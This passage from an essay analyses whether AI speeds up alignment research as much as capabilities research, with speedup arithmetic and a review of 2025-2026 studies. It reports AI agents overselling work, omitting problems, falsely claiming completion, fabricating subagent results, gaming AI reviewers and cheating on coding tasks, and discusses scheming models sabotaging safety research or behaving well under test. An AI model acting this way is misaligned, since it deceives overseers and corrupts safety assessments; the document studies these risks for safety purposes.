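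A larger limitation is that the study tested agents working alone, whereas u depends on how much faster people work with AI. A researcher might have saved weeks by taking the agent's literature survey and first hypotheses and choosing a better dataset, or lost days discovering that the agent's measure was circular. The original papers took months, and nobody gave a human researcher the same six days for comparison. The study is therefore good evidence that agents in mid-2026 couldn't supply the judgment for a whole project, but weak evidence about how much they help someone who can.

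### Choosing and ranking research questions

Predicting which of two ideas will work is one part of choosing what to study, and it is easy to test because researchers can try both. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes such a test. A language model receives a research goal, defined by a set of benchmarks, and two competing ideas for reaching it, and predicts which idea scores higher.

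Leading models of the time, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than guessing, even with an agent that looked up relevant papers for them. The researchers attribute this to a lack of training for the task. People develop this intuition through experience, and a model can train on far more papers than a person can read. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) supports that explanation, because small models trained on the outcomes of past comparisons matched or beat frontier models at picking the more successful idea.

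This is evidence against the view that only people can have research taste. How much time the forecaster would save depends on the choice a team faces. Suppose exactly one of two ideas works, and each takes a month to try. Picking at random, a team needs 1.5 months on average to find it. A forecaster that is right 70% of the time cuts this to 1.3 months, a speedup of 1.15, and a perfect forecaster cuts it to one month. If only one of ten ideas works, trying them in random order takes 5.5 months on average, so a perfect forecaster would make the search 5.5 times as fast. The 2026 study didn't measure how useful its forecaster would be to people developing ideas, and it covered only language processing.

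Both studies also count an idea as better if it scores higher on benchmarks. Someone had already decided that those benchmarks were worth improving on, which is the harder part of choosing a problem in alignment. Wentworth's Alice, who made no progress on getting an AI system to report what it knows, would have had no scores to compare.

Agents do less well when they choose the research question themselves. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a system that wrote five papers without any research input from people. AI reviewers judged the papers to be around workshop level, below main-conference level, and rated their novelty and generality low. The one or two sentences that set the research area strongly affected the kind of research the system produced.

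A much larger experiment had a similar result. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* reports on 936 studies that AI agents produced over 12 weeks, some of them on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. People chose broad themes, and the agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses. Of the recent human papers used for comparison, 89% introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. Without human direction, the agents tended to study small models and minor variations on existing benchmarks. This fits Anthropic's April study, where vague directions from people kept the agents from converging on the same ideas.

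Novelty isn't the same as value, since plenty of useful safety work is incremental. AI reviewers are also poor judges of novelty. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) cites research showing that they put more weight on technical validity and less on novelty than human reviewers do. Even so, noisy judging alone can't easily explain a gap between 89% and 20%.

AI can probably help rank ideas for improving an agreed measure, and newer models did better on Anthropic's test of next steps, which suggests that this help is growing. But agents working alone do worse than people at choosing the problem or the measure. We don't know how much agents help a person make that choice, because these studies all left it either to people or to agents.

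### Interpreting results

Automatic checks can miss bad work, and software gives the clearest example. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR ran AI agents from early 2025 on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. It scored their code with automated tests and then reviewed it by hand. The agents often wrote code that worked but that the projects couldn't use as written, because it lacked tests, broke formatting rules or had other flaws. According to a later METR progress report (2025), the code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed the manual review.

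A speedup estimate that only counted the time until the tests passed would have left out the time needed to make the code usable. These results are now out of date for code. By May 2026 Claude wrote most of the code that Anthropic merged, so code from agents can pass review. The problem is harder to fix in research, because papers don't come with tests.

*Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark from October 2026, examines how well agents carry out research once somebody else has chosen the direction. An agent receives a recent paper in the computational or physical sciences and a follow-up direction from its author, and has to do the work and write it up. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) gives results for 135 papers, which nine agents wrote on 15 such tasks. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, marked each paper on three sets of criteria:

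- integrity, such as whether the reported numbers match the recorded outputs and the described method matches the code
- completeness
- whether the work meets the standard a scientist in the field would expect

Only 21 papers passed on integrity, and none passed all three sets of criteria. A paper failed a set if it missed a single criterion, and human papers might also do badly on such a strict test. But most of the papers failed on integrity, even though checking whether a number in a paper matches the logs takes no deep judgment.

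Anyone who reads only the paper can easily miss such errors. In the experiment with 936 agent studies, the agents scored higher than human authors on rigour and on how well their claims matched their evidence, but they also overlooked errors in their own code. Towards the end, one of the labs started a journal whose reviewers ran the code and data. These reviewers caught flaws that AI reviewers had missed when they saw only the text. Someone who compares human and AI analyses by reading the write-ups could conclude that AI had sped up the analysis when it had mainly improved the writing.

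OpenAI's figures from November 2026 seem to contradict the idea that agents are weaker at interpretation. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives estimates for broader categories, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. If AI helped most where results are easiest to check, agents should have succeeded more often at infrastructure than at analysis.

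Agents' higher success rate on analysis than on building large systems may mean that they are better at analysis, or that researchers give them easier analysis tasks. OpenAI warns that changes in what people delegate may explain part of the rise in success over the year. Mistakes in analysis may also go unnoticed more often, since a misread chart can stay in a report, while faulty infrastructure tends to fail visibly. The success rates can't separate these explanations, so they don't show whether AI helps more or less with interpretation.

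In *I don't think we are close to "AI scientists"*, technology journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that AI is likely to have a lasting weakness because scientists keep forming new hunches as they watch their experiments, while a language model's weights stay fixed after training. An agent can take notes on its results, but Lee thinks it can't turn them into the kind of intuition that people find hard to put into words. Kirgis and colleagues mention an Epoch AI test that fits this view. Several frontier models, including Opus 4.8, played a complex board game and kept notes on what they had learned, but they were no better after 30 attempts. The result is evidence about learning within a project, which matters less when an experiment resembles published ones, because the model has already learned from those in training.

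The evidence on interpretation indicates that agents' unsupervised conclusions are often unreliable. It doesn't give a value for u, because u depends on how long a person takes to find the errors.

### Work that looks finished

The time people spend finding errors also depends on whether agents report their own failures. In the April 2026 Redwood Research blog post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt writes that AI systems oversell their work, play down or omit problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. He finds this mostly on large or difficult tasks, tasks other than straightforward software engineering, and tasks that a program can't easily check.

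If he is right, speedup estimates will be least accurate for the work that is hardest to measure, because an estimate that relies on the agent to report when a task is finished will record a short time for an incomplete result.

Greenblatt's account comes from his own use of the models and doesn't say how often each fault occurs. He also notes that many people, especially at AI companies, disagree with him and think the models genuinely try to do what people ask. Kirgis and colleagues found better behaviour than he describes. They reviewed the agents' records and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a result look better. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the lead agent, which was told to double-check their work, caught all five.

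One of their agents declared the project complete with seven hours left, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. But it acknowledged that the paper fell short. So incomplete work doesn't always come with a false claim of success, and instructions to check the work may help a good deal. Neither source measures how much human time such checks save.

### Conceptual argument

The strongest evidence that AI can reason its way to new ideas comes from mathematics. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (summer 2026) presents ten results that each solve a long-standing open problem or make substantial progress on one. OpenAI had already published an AI-generated disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture in May. The ten results came from an early version of Astra. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that Astra's results cover fields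 as different as high-dimensional geometry and cryptography.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, notes that OpenAI chose problems whose main result had seen no progress for at least a decade, and that it claims to have spent less than $2,000 on each. He adds that OpenAI didn't say how many problems it spent $2,000 on and failed to solve. If it tried a hundred to get these ten, each solution cost about $20,000. That would still be cheap, but anyone estimating how much time the model would save on their own problem needs to know the success rate.

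These results make it hard to argue that AI can't do difficult, original thinking. But mathematicians had stated the problems precisely, and they can check whether a proof is right. OpenAI also published material in Lean 4, a formal language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Proofs are harder to check without a formal version. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which covers its attempts at ten research-level problems, OpenAI warned that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

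Carlsmith's definition of conceptual research excludes mathematics for this reason, but includes arguments that a plan would keep a superintelligent AI system safe. Researchers who can turn an alignment question into a precise conjecture may benefit from AI as much as mathematicians do. But with a concept such as agency, much of the problem is finding the right definition, and a correct proof based on the wrong definition would be useless.

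Nobody can tell, then, how much AI helps with conceptual argument. An assistant could save a researcher months by raising good objections to a safety plan, or waste as much of their time by producing fluent arguments with a subtle flaw, and Greenblatt's complaint suggests that it wouldn't point out the flaw. The success in mathematics is a reason not to assume that u is close to 1 here, but it isn't enough to estimate a higher value.

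### Whether many attempts can replace taste

Anthropic suggested in its summary of the weak-to-strong study that running many cheap, varied experiments might make up for a lack of research taste. This works only if the attempts differ and somebody can pick out the good ones without much effort.

Agents don't reliably produce varied attempts. Left to themselves, the agents behind the 936 studies clustered around small models and minor variants of existing benchmarks, and in the personas project the agent's hypotheses, as Africa put it, "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Kirgis and colleagues suspect that several more weeks wouldn't have changed this. People can add variety by assigning different directions, as in the April study, but then they are supplying some of the research taste.

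Picking out the good attempts may be the bigger difficulty. Suppose one in a hundred agent-written papers contains an important result, and a reviewer always recognises that paper but also accepts 5% of the others. Out of 100 papers, the reviewer will accept about six, and about five of those will contain no important result. Reviewing all 100 at two days each takes 200 working days.

Real reviewers make many more mistakes. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

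AI reviewers are cheaper than human reviewers, but agents can learn to exploit them. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* cites one experiment in which fabricated papers received scores high enough for acceptance, and another in which rewording a paper changed its score without changing its content. If AI reviewers select the work, agents may get better at scoring well without getting better at research. Researchers quoted by MIT Sloan make the same point about AI at work in general, calling the use of AI to check AI a "tempting shortcut". They expect checking to get harder and slower as AI takes on longer tasks.

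AI might still be able to replace human taste, though. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but they gave serious and minor flaws similar weight. If further tests show that such reviewers can also recognise good papers, developers could train agents to satisfy them, and models would then learn taste from feedback as they do other skills. The 2026 forecasting study proposes using its models in a similar way, to reward agents for promising ideas.

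Both sides could be right about different work. Anthropic's suggestion is plausible for searches in which attempts can be scored reliably, as they nearly can in mathematics. Where judging an attempt takes nearly as long as making one, more attempts mainly add to the backlog of the people who judge them.

### How researchers rate the help they get

OpenAI's staff have given the closest thing to a rating of how much AI helps with each kind of work. For the company's November 2026 report, researchers described where the central ideas behind two recent models had come from. Those in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models, according to the summary in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

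Researchers who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, gave different answers for the two models. For GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, they too credited people with all the central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, they described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea but couldn't get it to work well until Codex suggested a change.

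Safety researchers therefore reported less help with ideas than some of their colleagues in capabilities research, as the streetlight hypothesis predicts. But these are a few people's recollections, and people may underrate a suggestion that came up halfway through a conversation. Safety monitoring is only one part of alignment research. Asking where the central ideas came from also misses smaller kinds of help, such as spotting a confound or finding a relevant paper.

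According to Infobae, some staff said that agents lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop" that people must review closely before scaling it up. TechRadar lists research judgment and planning experiments among the remaining weaknesses, though staff can now test experimental tools in one day instead of several.

Other answers show that researchers value the agents highly, but not what they value them for. In one poll, 27 of 28 preferred working with the latest internal model to working with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. In a survey, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep coding agents for three months. If a team's output is proportional to its headcount, this implies that agents make each remaining person about 1.67 times as productive (1 / 0.6). The 60/40 project reaches 2.17 without any help on judgment, so the survey is compatible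 with u = 1 or higher.

The current value, whatever it is, may not last. One OpenAI researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. The pretraining team's answers had already changed between the September and November models.

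## Telling whether safety research keeps pace with capabilities

Safety research could fall far behind capabilities research even if a developer accurately measures a tenfold speedup from AI in both. This is because the measured part may be a much smaller share of safety research than of capabilities research.

### How equal measurements can hide a gap

In an invented example, verifiable tasks took up 60% of safety researchers' time before AI, as in the 60/40 project, and 85% of capabilities researchers' time. AI makes these tasks ten times as fast in both fields and doesn't help with anything else. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes capabilities researchers 8.5 + 15 = 23.5 hours and safety researchers 6 + 40 = 46 hours. The whole-project speedup is therefore 4.26 for capabilities, almost twice the 2.17 for safety, but anyone who timed only the verifiable tasks would find a tenfold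 speedup in both fields.

The gap widens as AI gets better at verifiable tasks:

| Speedup of verifiable tasks in both fields | Capabilities research | Safety research | Capabilities ÷ safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.74 | 1.43 | 1.22 |
| 10x | 4.26 | 2.17 | 1.96 |
| 100x | 6.31 | 2.46 | 2.56 |
| No time at all | 6.67 | 2.5 | 2.67 |

The measurements in every row show AI speeding up safety and capabilities research equally. This is nearly true when the tools are weak, so a developer that checked the measurements early and found them roughly right shouldn't rely on that check once the tools are stronger.

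If AI makes the measured work 10 times as fast, safety research matches the speedup in capabilities research only if AI also cuts safety research's 40 unmeasured hours to 17.5, a speedup of about 2.3, without doing the same for capabilities research. If AI makes the unmeasured work about 2.3 times as fast in both fields, the overall speedup is 6.64 for capabilities research and 4.26 for safety research.

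These figures assume fixed proportions. Under Cobb-Douglas, where experiments can partly replace judgment, capabilities research speeds up by a factor of 7.08 and safety research by 3.98, so the capabilities speedup is still 1.78 times as large. If experiments can completely replace judgment, both fields speed up tenfold and the measured tie is accurate. Equal measurements are therefore good evidence of parity only for someone who thinks that enough experiments can replace judgment in safety research, or that the unmeasured parts don't matter for some other reason.

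### When the bias cancels out

The tie is also real if both fields have the same task shares and AI helps equally with the unmeasured part of each. For example, if verifiable tasks take 60% of the time in both fields and AI speeds up only those tasks, by a factor of ten, each field speeds up by a factor of 2.17. The tenfold estimate is far too high for both, but it is correct that they speed up equally. Someone who only wants to know which field is gaining on the other could then ignore the bias.

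This is exact only when the measured speedups are equal. Suppose verifiable tasks make up 60% of the work in both fields, and AI speeds them up tenfold in capabilities research and fivefold in safety research. The ratio of the measured speedups is 2. The whole-project speedups are 2.17 and 1.92, a ratio of only 1.13, so in this case the bias makes safety research look further behind than it is.

Timing only the coding can also hide a disadvantage for capabilities research, which often has to wait for large training runs. If 30 of the 85 verifiable hours are spent on waiting that AI can't shorten, work that used to take 100 hours now takes 5.5 + 30 + 15 = 50.5 hours. The speedup is 1.98, slightly below the 2.17 for safety research.

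Streetlight bias doesn't always favour capabilities. Its direction depends on how researchers in each field spend their time, and there is little data on that. Chan and colleagues suggest that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure. For example, if AI systems try to hide their misbehaviour, researchers may struggle to tell whether safety is improving.

### Tests that are unsafe to run

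In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, Griffin attributes the difference to what happens when researchers test their work directly. Researchers learn the most from direct tests, but these can do harm, while safe tests may measure the wrong thing. For example, giving a new drug to patients shows whether it works, but a patient may die if it fails, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not show what it does in the body.

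Developers of AI that makes money can move from safe tests to direct ones in small steps. They could train a model to increase the value of a virtual trading account, then a real one, then a whole company by any legal means. Each step is riskier than the one before, but an irresponsible company could get some useful feedback even from the final step. Developers can also get feedback on fuzzy tasks this way. A document about company culture is hard to score, but profits may eventually show whether it helped. Similarly, a capabilities idea that is hard to judge by itself can eventually be judged by whether it improves benchmark performance.

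Alignment researchers can't safely test their work by releasing a misaligned superintelligence and correcting it after a catastrophe. Their safe tests are indirect, and some are risky to optimise for. For instance, training AI to produce research that looks good to human evaluators may produce research that looks good but isn't. Automating capabilities research could also produce a misaligned system, but Griffin's point is that collecting feedback on that research isn't what makes it dangerous.

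This argument applies to the unmeasured part of research as well as to the task shares. A new idea for a training method may be as fuzzy as a new idea for detecting deception, but a few months later the training method has a score. Developers can collect thousands of such results and train a model to predict which ideas will work, as in the 2026 forecasting study. AI could then become good at judgment in capabilities research while still helping little with judgment in safety research. If AI made the unmeasured part 2.3 times as fast in capabilities research alone, the speedups in the example would be 6.64 for capabilities and 2.17 for safety, a ratio of about 3.

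### Capabilities research needs judgment too

An 85% share for capabilities research may be too high. Carlsmith describes parts of that research as ordinary science, which requires creativity, taste, interpreting data and choosing between experiments. If the share is 70% instead, the speedup of capabilities research in the example falls from 4.26 to 2.70, which is only 1.24 times the speedup of safety research.

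Capabilities researchers face some of the same problems in judging AI's work. Models already cheat on the kinds of coding tasks that capabilities research depends on, and an assistant that flatters its users could endorse a company's flawed plan for building more powerful AI. Companies have strong commercial reasons to solve these problems. Carlsmith expects some of the solutions to help alignment research too, though he is less hopeful about conceptual research.

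Capabilities research also requires judgment, which is a good reason to doubt that nearly all of it is verifiable, but its results are still easier to check than those of alignment research. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay points out that people can ultimately check capabilities research against outcomes such as revenue and try again after a failure, while alignment research has to rely on human judgment that may be faulty. Carlsmith largely agrees, and thinks it "very possible" that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate.

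One reader of Griffin's note is more hopeful because AI progress has been fast but continuous, with shorter gaps between releases. If the next model differs only slightly from the current one, tests on the current one are a better guide to what to expect. Griffin treats this as an open question, along with how much experimental work on today's models has taught anyone about superhuman ones, and the argument partly depends on both.

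The same reader observes that alignment research without a measurable goal is hard for people too. Poor feedback may therefore slow the research about equally with and without AI, in which case it doesn't reduce the speedup. It reduces the speedup only if it hurts AI's work more than people's, or if people need longer to check what AI produces.

### A forecast for ten research areas

A January 2026 forecast compared capabilities research and safety research area by area, estimating the order in which AI would make progress in each area ten times as fast as today. In the forecast, most areas of capabilities research reach that speed before most areas of safety research.

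The forecast covers five areas in each field and rates them from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher ratings for areas that AI should find easier to speed up:

- how long the tasks are
- how far the work depends on engineering and routine, as opposed to new insights
- how much data there is to train on
- how good the feedback is
- how far the work depends on labour, as opposed to computing power
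- how much damage an AI system could do by sabotaging the research
- how much AI companies want to automate it

Feedback and computing power have the largest weights. The author skimmed papers and AI-written reports on each area, gave ratings, and combined them with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT.

Capabilities research scores 6.45 on average and safety research 5.21. Agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, scores highest, at 7.35, and alignment theory scores lowest, at 4.04. But the two groups' scores overlap. Improving pretraining algorithms scores only 5.37, because experiments need so much computing power. Interpretability, evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and AI control, which studies how to use models safely even if they can't be trusted, all score higher.

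The author spent about a week on the forecast, asks readers to take the conclusions lightly, and warns that they are sensitive to the weights. The published ratings suggest that the overall order is more robust than this warning implies. Capabilities research averages 7.5 for feedback and safety research 3.4, but safety's higher average for computing power, 8.1 against 4.5, almost cancels this advantage. Most of capabilities research's overall lead comes from factors with lower weights, especially safety's need for insight, the risk of sabotage and the companies' incentives. If only the weight on computing power changed, it would have to more than double, from 2.5 to about 5.4, before the two overall averages were equal.

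The ratings are a bigger weakness, since they are the impressions of one person and three chatbots. The model also leaves out delays caused by people, the effects of partial automation, and researchers moving between areas. A lead of 1.24 points doesn't correspond to any particular number of months. The author acknowledges that better AI might speed up every area at nearly the same time, which would make the order much less important.

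One commenter objected that the forecast gave too much weight to scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues its own goals. A scheming model might sabotage safety research while helping with capabilities, but the commenter thought there was a significant chance that the relevant models wouldn't scheme. The author replied that the conclusion would hold without this factor, and the ratings support this, since the lead only shrinks from 1.24 to 0.94 points.

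The commenter also expected feedback in capabilities research to get slower. Once a model can do most tasks that take a week, developers need very long tests to tell whether the next model is better, unless they find a quick substitute. In pretraining, they can already measure how well a model predicts text. Work on efficiency doesn't need a substitute, because it makes the same model cheaper to train or run. Other capabilities work will increasingly lack quick feedback. Safety researchers already use shorter tests, because they could never run the most natural one, which would be to let an AI system gain enough power to take over and see whether it does.

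### Alignment failures that take days to appear

Chen and colleagues, who ran Anthropic's August study, don't expect alignment progress to stop, but they are concerned that it may be slower than capabilities progress, where feedback is easier to get. Their agents could try so many methods because each test was short. Harder failures may appear only when a model works as an agent for days, and researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably.

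Each run could last up to 48 hours, which gives one agent time for at most 96 half-hour training sessions. The agent can't observe a failure that takes three days to appear. More computers would let it test several methods at once, but it would still have to wait three days to learn from any of them.

Both the commenter and Chen and colleagues could be right, because longer tasks make testing slower in both fields. How much each field slows depends on whether its researchers can find short tests that predict the results of long ones. A capabilities team can check a short test by running a few long ones and comparing the results. An alignment team can do the same for failures that appear after three days in a laboratory, but not for failures that appear only once a model could do serious harm. Chen and colleagues propose training models to forecast which fixes will work, so that researchers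 spend long experiments on the most promising ones, but training such a forecaster would also require results from long experiments.

### Whether alignment is ready in time

A ratio of speedups can be misleading even if both speedups are correct. In a footnote, Griffin points out that progress in alignment and progress in capabilities have no common unit, so saying that one is going "as fast as" the other is imprecise. Aligning a model might take much less research than building it, or much more. The important question is whether people have solved alignment for a given level of capability by the time a model with that capability exists.

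Safety research can finish in time even if AI speeds it up only about half as much as capabilities work. Suppose the next model requires capabilities work that would have taken four years without AI, and aligning it requires safety work that would have taken a year and a half. At the invented speedups of 4.26 for capabilities and 2.17 for safety, the model arrives in 11.3 months and the safety work is done in 8.3 months.

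If aligning the model requires three years of safety work instead, that work takes 16.6 months and finishes more than five months after the model arrives. A developer that believed both measured tenfold speedups would expect the model in 4.8 months and the safety work in 3.6, with more than a month to spare.

If AI speeds up safety and capabilities research equally, safety research finishes in time as long as it needs no more work than capabilities research, measured in years at each field's old pace. If capabilities research speeds up by a factor of 4.26 and safety research by 2.17, safety research finishes in time only if it needs at most 51% as much work. Even perfect estimates of both speedups could show only that developers have time for less safety work than before, not that safety is keeping pace, because nobody knows how much work alignment needs.

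The deadline can also move. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) emphasises that better models speed up the research that produces their successors, so a deadline calculated from today's pace may be too late. A developer can postpone the deadline by using less computing power for capabilities research. In a scenario from *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), halving that research delays completion by 4.1 months. How much the delay helps depends on what safety researchers can accomplish in those months. A developer that has overestimated how much AI speeds up their work will think that a short delay is enough.

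### How ten sound papers can mislead

The error becomes dangerous when a developer uses the research to decide whether to deploy a model. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to align the next. The agents and human researchers study the new model, and their research goes into an overall safety assessment. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys the model and uses it to work on its successor.

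This plan can fail because the agents sabotage the research, or because nobody finds a way to align the new model. In the second case, the developer at least knows it has failed. Bowkis and colleagues focus on cases where the agents aren't scheming and the assessment looks convincing but contains errors nobody has noticed.

Some of these errors could be in individual papers. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, and a reviewer might not look for it. Reviewers may also have less time for each paper as agents produce more of them. People easily catch many of today's errors, but this may change as agents take on work that is harder to check.

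An assessment can also be wrong even when every paper it relies on is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming. If all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory is wrong, they can all be misleading.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Before reading the papers, the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the new model is scheming. Each paper reports a test that a non-scheming model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time. But each paper has a 10% chance of depending on a false assumption, in which case a scheming model always passes its test. The new model passes all ten tests.

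If the ten papers depend on ten unrelated assumptions, a scheming model passes any one test with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55. It passes all ten with probability 0.55^10, or about 0.0025. The chance that the new model is scheming is therefore 0.0025 / 1.0025, or about 0.25%.

If all ten papers share one assumption, a scheming model passes every test with a probability of 0.9 × 0.5^10 + 0.1, or about 0.101. The chance that the new model is scheming is then 0.101 / 1.101, or about 9.2%. Each paper is as reliable as before, but a developer that treats the papers as independent underestimates the risk by a factor of 36.

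Ninety more papers that rely on the same assumption reduce the risk only from 9.2% to 9.1%. Work that reduces the doubt about the assumption from 10% to 5% reduces the risk to 4.8%. If AI makes it much faster to run tests and write papers but doesn't help anyone examine the assumption, the developer can measure a large speedup and learn almost nothing more about whether the model is safe.

Human researchers also share assumptions, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI because copies of the same model have the same weights and training data, and because an assessment may draw on far more papers. Methods from safety engineering can help map the known connections, but some will be unknown. A developer could avoid combining hundreds of papers by having an agent pick the few most important, but would then have to trust the agent's choice.

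The argument shows how a confident assessment could be wrong, but not how often this would happen. It still gives a developer good reason not to measure safety progress by the number of favourable studies.

### Using checkable work to improve the rest

Carlsmith offers the most promising solution to this problem. He argues that if AI can do empirical alignment research as well as top human experts, people can use it to get better at judging the research they can't yet check. Empirical research, the fast part of the work in the speedup formula, would then speed up the slow part.

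Much of this would be research on scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people evaluate AI's work. People might break a hard question into easier ones, or listen to AI systems argue for different answers. Researchers could try many methods on questions whose answers they know and keep the methods that lead judges to the right answers. They could also plant errors in philosophical arguments and see which methods expose the errors. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing non-experts on questions that experts can judge, and testing agents on recent research whose results weren't in their training data.

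Researchers could also study the AI systems themselves, by looking inside a model for signs of its goals or by measuring how well its behaviour on tasks they can check predicts its behaviour on harder ones. Carlsmith thinks a huge amount of expert-level research of this kind would plausibly help quite a lot, though he isn't sure.

If he is right, a low speedup for safety research today could rise quickly once better methods of evaluation exist. But this works only if the models aren't scheming, or if people can detect it when they are. A scheming model could behave well in every experiment to win trust for work that nobody can check.

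The methods also have to work where nobody knows the right answer. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of average crowd workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even with the task broken into pieces and AI systems debating the details. But he argues that people don't need to judge superhuman research at first, only research at the level of the best human experts, which should be much easier. Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful, because existing oversight methods have no satisfactory way to combine evidence that shares unknown assumptions. A method could help people judge each of the ten papers correctly and still leave them with a wrong estimate of the overall risk.

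The first stage also can't depend on a lot of conceptual research that AI isn't yet trusted to do, or the plan becomes circular. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic about this, but that is a judgment about how the research will go, and the experiments so far don't test it.

Finally, the help has to come early enough and benefit safety research enough. In the example where alignment needs three years of work and the model arrives in 11.3 months, safety research finishes on time if its unmeasured part becomes 2.3 times as fast within about the first six months and capabilities research gets no such help. If better evaluation methods speed up judgment equally in both fields, the model also arrives sooner. Even with that help from the first day, the safety work would take 8.5 months and the model would arrive in 7.2.

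Companies have a commercial interest in solving evaluation problems. Their solutions can help safety research, but can also bring forward the date by which that research is needed. Carlsmith considers restraint on capabilities extremely important even if people succeed in automating alignment research.

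## Reporting a speedup so that the unmeasured part shows

A developer deciding how long to hold back its next model needs to know how fast its safety research is going, and a speedup for coding and experiments doesn't answer that. The estimate has to cover the rest of the research too, even if the only figure available is a guess. This procedure keeps the guess in view:

1. List the tasks of the research before measuring anything.
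2. Use time logs to find what share of the hours each task took before AI.
3. Measure the speedup of the tasks whose results someone can check.
4. Give a range for the speedup of the other tasks, and explain where it comes from.
5. Combine the parts and report the whole as an interval.
6. State which tasks nobody measured.

In the 60/40 project, the team has measured a tenfold speedup on the verifiable tasks and thinks the speedup on the rest is between 0.8x and 3x. At the low end, the project takes 6 + 50 = 56 hours instead of 100, a speedup of 1.8x. At the high end, it takes 6 + 13.3 = 19.3 hours, a speedup of 5.2x. The team should report a range of 1.8x to 5.2x for the whole project, even though the 10x is the only speedup it has measured.

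### Listing the tasks and logging the hours

The list of tasks has to come first, because a team that starts from its benchmark results will mostly list tasks that have benchmarks. The six areas of work from Epoch AI's interviews are a reasonable starting point. An alignment team should add overall safety assessments and checking AI's output, a task that didn't exist before AI.

Tasks can still drop out later because nobody can score them. Suppose a team gives an agent 100 tasks, can score only 60, and finds that the agent succeeded at 48 of those. The team reports a success rate of 80%, but the true rate for all 100 tasks could be anything from 48% to 88%, depending on how the agent did on the 40 unscored tasks. A reader can spot this when the results cover fewer tasks than the team assigned, and should suspect it when a report gives percentages without counts.

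To track how researchers spend their hours, Chan and colleagues propose software that uses AI to classify on-screen activity into categories such as designing experiments, interpreting data and reviewing AI-generated work. They rate this as moderately feasible, since someone has to write the software and address employees' privacy concerns. Although time logs don't measure a speedup, they show more of the unmeasured part than the other metrics discussed here, because they count hours of judgment as well as hours of coding.

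The software also has a streetlight problem, because it misses work done away from a screen, such as when a researcher works out what a result means while walking home. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this and also warn that hours can shift because a company changed its priorities. Researchers could add the off-screen hours by hand, but they would have to rely on memory.

A more common problem is that the log starts too late. The share f in the speedup formula has to come from before AI, when few teams kept detailed logs. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, for example, builds its task list from recent work. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and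 a separate Claude rated the level of automation.

That list suits an index of how the company works today, but it would be a poor source for f because by July 2026 Claude was already writing most of the company's code. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objects more broadly to measuring the fraction of work that AI does, arguing that having AI changes what work a company takes on.

Readers can easily tell that shares were measured after automation if the report gives the dates of the log. Categories such as "prompting an agent" and a surprisingly small share for coding are also signs.

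A team that has only a recent log can still use it, because averaging the speedups, weighted by hours worked with AI, gives the correct overall speedup. If verifiable tasks now take 13% of the hours, the low estimate is 0.13 × 10 + 0.87 × 0.8 = 2.0 and the high estimate is 0.13 × 10 + 0.87 × 3 = 3.9. The team should add that this interval describes its current mix of projects, some of which nobody would have started without AI.

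### Measuring what someone can check

One metric Chan and colleagues recommend is AI's performance on tests of research skills. Companies already publish many such results, so the main costs are designing new tests, computing power and engineers' time. But the researchers found that current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and neglect other parts of research, such as coming up with ideas and deciding which to pursue. The benchmarks they cite include SWE-bench, in which a model fixes real software problems, and PaperBench, in which it replicates published papers.

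They call for more tests of how well AI chooses ideas and does safety work such as interpretability and red teaming. A company could then compare AI's progress on safety tasks with its progress on capabilities tasks. This would be an improvement, but each new test still needs a score, so work that can't be scored would remain unmeasured.

Benchmarks miss a lot even within the measured part of research. Real research has vaguer goals and slower feedback than benchmark tasks, and it requires people to coordinate. Test questions can leak into a model's training data, and results depend on the software that runs the agent. Most benchmarks have the agent work alone, so they don't measure how much faster a person works with its help.

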